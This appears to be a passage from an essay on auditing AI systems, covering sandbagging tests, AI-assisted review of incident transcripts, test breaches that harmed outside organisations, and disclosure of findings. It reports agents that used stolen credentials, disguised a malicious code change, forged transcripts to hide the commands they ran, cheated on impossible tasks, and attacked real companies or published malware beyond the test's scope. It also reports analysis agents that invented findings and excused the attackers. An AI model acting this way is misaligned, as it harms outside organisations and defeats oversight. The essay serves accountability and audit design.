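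An auditor can partly separate the possible causes of a low score. If the score rises with a bigger budget or better tools, the first test was too weak. If it jumps after training on a single correct answer, the model may have been holding back. If nothing raises the score, the model may still be capable of more than the auditor's methods can show.

### AI systems that read the evidence

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why auditors now need AI to do much of their reading. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another. If the transcripts had averaged two million tokens (an invented figure, probably low), one person working full-time would have needed about 65 years to read them.

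The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They got the much larger set only on the third visit, and then revised their report substantially. METR has said a full independent investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

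The investigators went through the material using agents running on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free credit. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues tried to check it by hand, but often had to rely on the agents' findings without verifying them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports.

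The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. The analysis agent did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the first one's assessment, it suggested that the assessment might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from its fellow attackers.

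GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. Most of the rest ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their analysis agents lying, but they can't rule it out and aren't confident they would have noticed.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. The attacking agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and the investigators found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful forgeries would have been harder to detect, and the AI classifier used to search for forgeries missed some of the crude ones.

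Auditors who use an AI system to help examine a model may have to consider whether that system is a copy of the model. Financial auditors also rely on software, and sometimes on the work of the client's own internal auditors, but they can interview an internal auditor, check her record and ask who pays her. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a milder version of the copying problem about Anthropic's tests, in which most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they judged, so they may agree only because they share its assumptions.

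An auditor could use another company's model, but few developers would let a rival's system read their confidential transcripts. An open model running on the developer's own machines would avoid that problem, though it may be less capable. Whichever model reads the evidence, the auditor should plant faults in the files to test whether the model reports them. The auditor should also have people read a random sample of the files as well as the passages the model selected.

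The contract should also guarantee the computing that the auditors need. OpenAI's safety filters at first hindered the investigators, and OpenAI had to switch them off and raise the limit on how much text the agents could process. A less cooperative developer could slow an audit considerably by leaving its ordinary limits in place.

Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller study. Refusing to use AI would therefore not have made the investigation more reliable.

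### Tests that harm outsiders

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests in an environment run by the security firm Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access and neither company knew.

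In one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after identifying the system as real.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude had noted early on that publishing it would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because its computers showed the year as 2026.

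In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, which is the opposite of the mistake auditors usually fear. A model that has learned that nothing in a test is real may, when it makes this mistake, do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

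Tests in other fields have also caused harm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test, and people hired to attack a computer network sometimes break it. But everyone knew the Chernobyl reactor could do harm, whereas Irregular's test environment contained only invented companies, and the victims had no connection with the test until the system being tested found them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* concludes that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

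Each failure suggests a containment clause.

| What went wrong in 2026 | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Neither company knew the test machines could reach the internet | Someone who didn't build the environment tries every way out before testing starts |
| An invented company shared its name with a real website | The tester checks all invented names against real websites and software packages |
| The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look | The prompt lists the permitted targets and tells the model to stop at anything else |
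| The earliest breach dates from April, and nobody noticed until July | Somebody with the power to stop the test monitors it live |
| Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack were impossible, so agents looked for ways to cheat | The tester removes impossible tasks, or gives credit for reporting one |
| Anthropic told the victims three days after it had identified the breaches | The first party to suspect a breach warns the victim immediately |

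Spot checks can't replace live monitoring. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that only six had led to a breach. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had an 88 per cent chance of including none of the six.

Without a working internet, a sealed test environment is less realistic, and so easier for a model to recognise as a test. Anthropic wants the field to discuss how to weigh realism against the danger. A sensible compromise is to give live internet access only to the tests that need it, and to monitor those most closely.

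Liability for harm to outsiders is harder to settle by contract, because the victims haven't signed the contract and can sue whoever they think is responsible. A safe harbour clause protects the auditor only from claims by the developer. The contract can still determine which company pays in the end. Suppose a firm charges $1 million for testing and causes $10 million of damage. If the firm alone is liable, it may go bankrupt and leave the victims with little. If the developer always pays, the firm has less reason to be careful.

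The developer could compensate outsiders first, then recover part of the cost from the audit firm if it skipped a required check. Both should be insured, and they need to read their policies before testing starts because some insurers exclude AI harms.

### Findings that help attackers

Software companies have dealt with dangerous findings for decades. Someone who discovers a security hole usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes after the fix. Much of this carries over to AI, but the procedure is less settled. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he had no standard way to report a flaw in an AI model. For instance, if other companies build the model into their products, the flaw affects all of them, and it isn't clear whom to tell.

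AI models can also be harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter that a determined attacker can get around. If auditors find that a publicly downloadable model can help make a weapon, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

So far this is a sharper form of a familiar problem. With AI, publication can also help the audited system itself, which is new. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper describing the test they were taking. The paper led them to believe, wrongly, that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they put great effort into finding ways to falsify those transcripts. Donnelly and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models may behave more safely in tests once training has taught them how such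 tests work, even if they never mention being tested.

Publishing an audit's tests can give an AI system an advantage on them, as old exam papers do for students, whereas a car can't learn from a published crash test. An auditor could give the full coverage record to the commissioner and a second auditor, publish a summary, and withhold the exact tests until it has replaced them. Other researchers would have less to check until then, so the contract should set a date for publishing the rest.

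### Where auditing is easier in AI

Auditors of AI systems also have advantages that auditors of factories, banks or human employees lack. A second auditor can test an identical copy of the model, whereas a factory's waste in Gujarat might have changed by the time anybody remeasured it. Auditors can also run the same prompt a thousand times, or change one line and leave everything else alone, as peralice did with Claude Fable.

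Machines also make it practical to search all the records. Anthropic began its review of the 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for faults in its models. According to Infobae, the agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that the results depend on the agents' access and resources, and don't show how often such faults occur in real use.

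These advantages don't extend to the companies that make the models. An auditor can't, for example, rerun a board meeting to see whether the directors would overrule the safety team again.

Auditors also depend on the developer for access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had carried out most of it, so the investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't question it further. Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution, but a contract should require the developer to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident and to let the auditor test it in a sealed environment.
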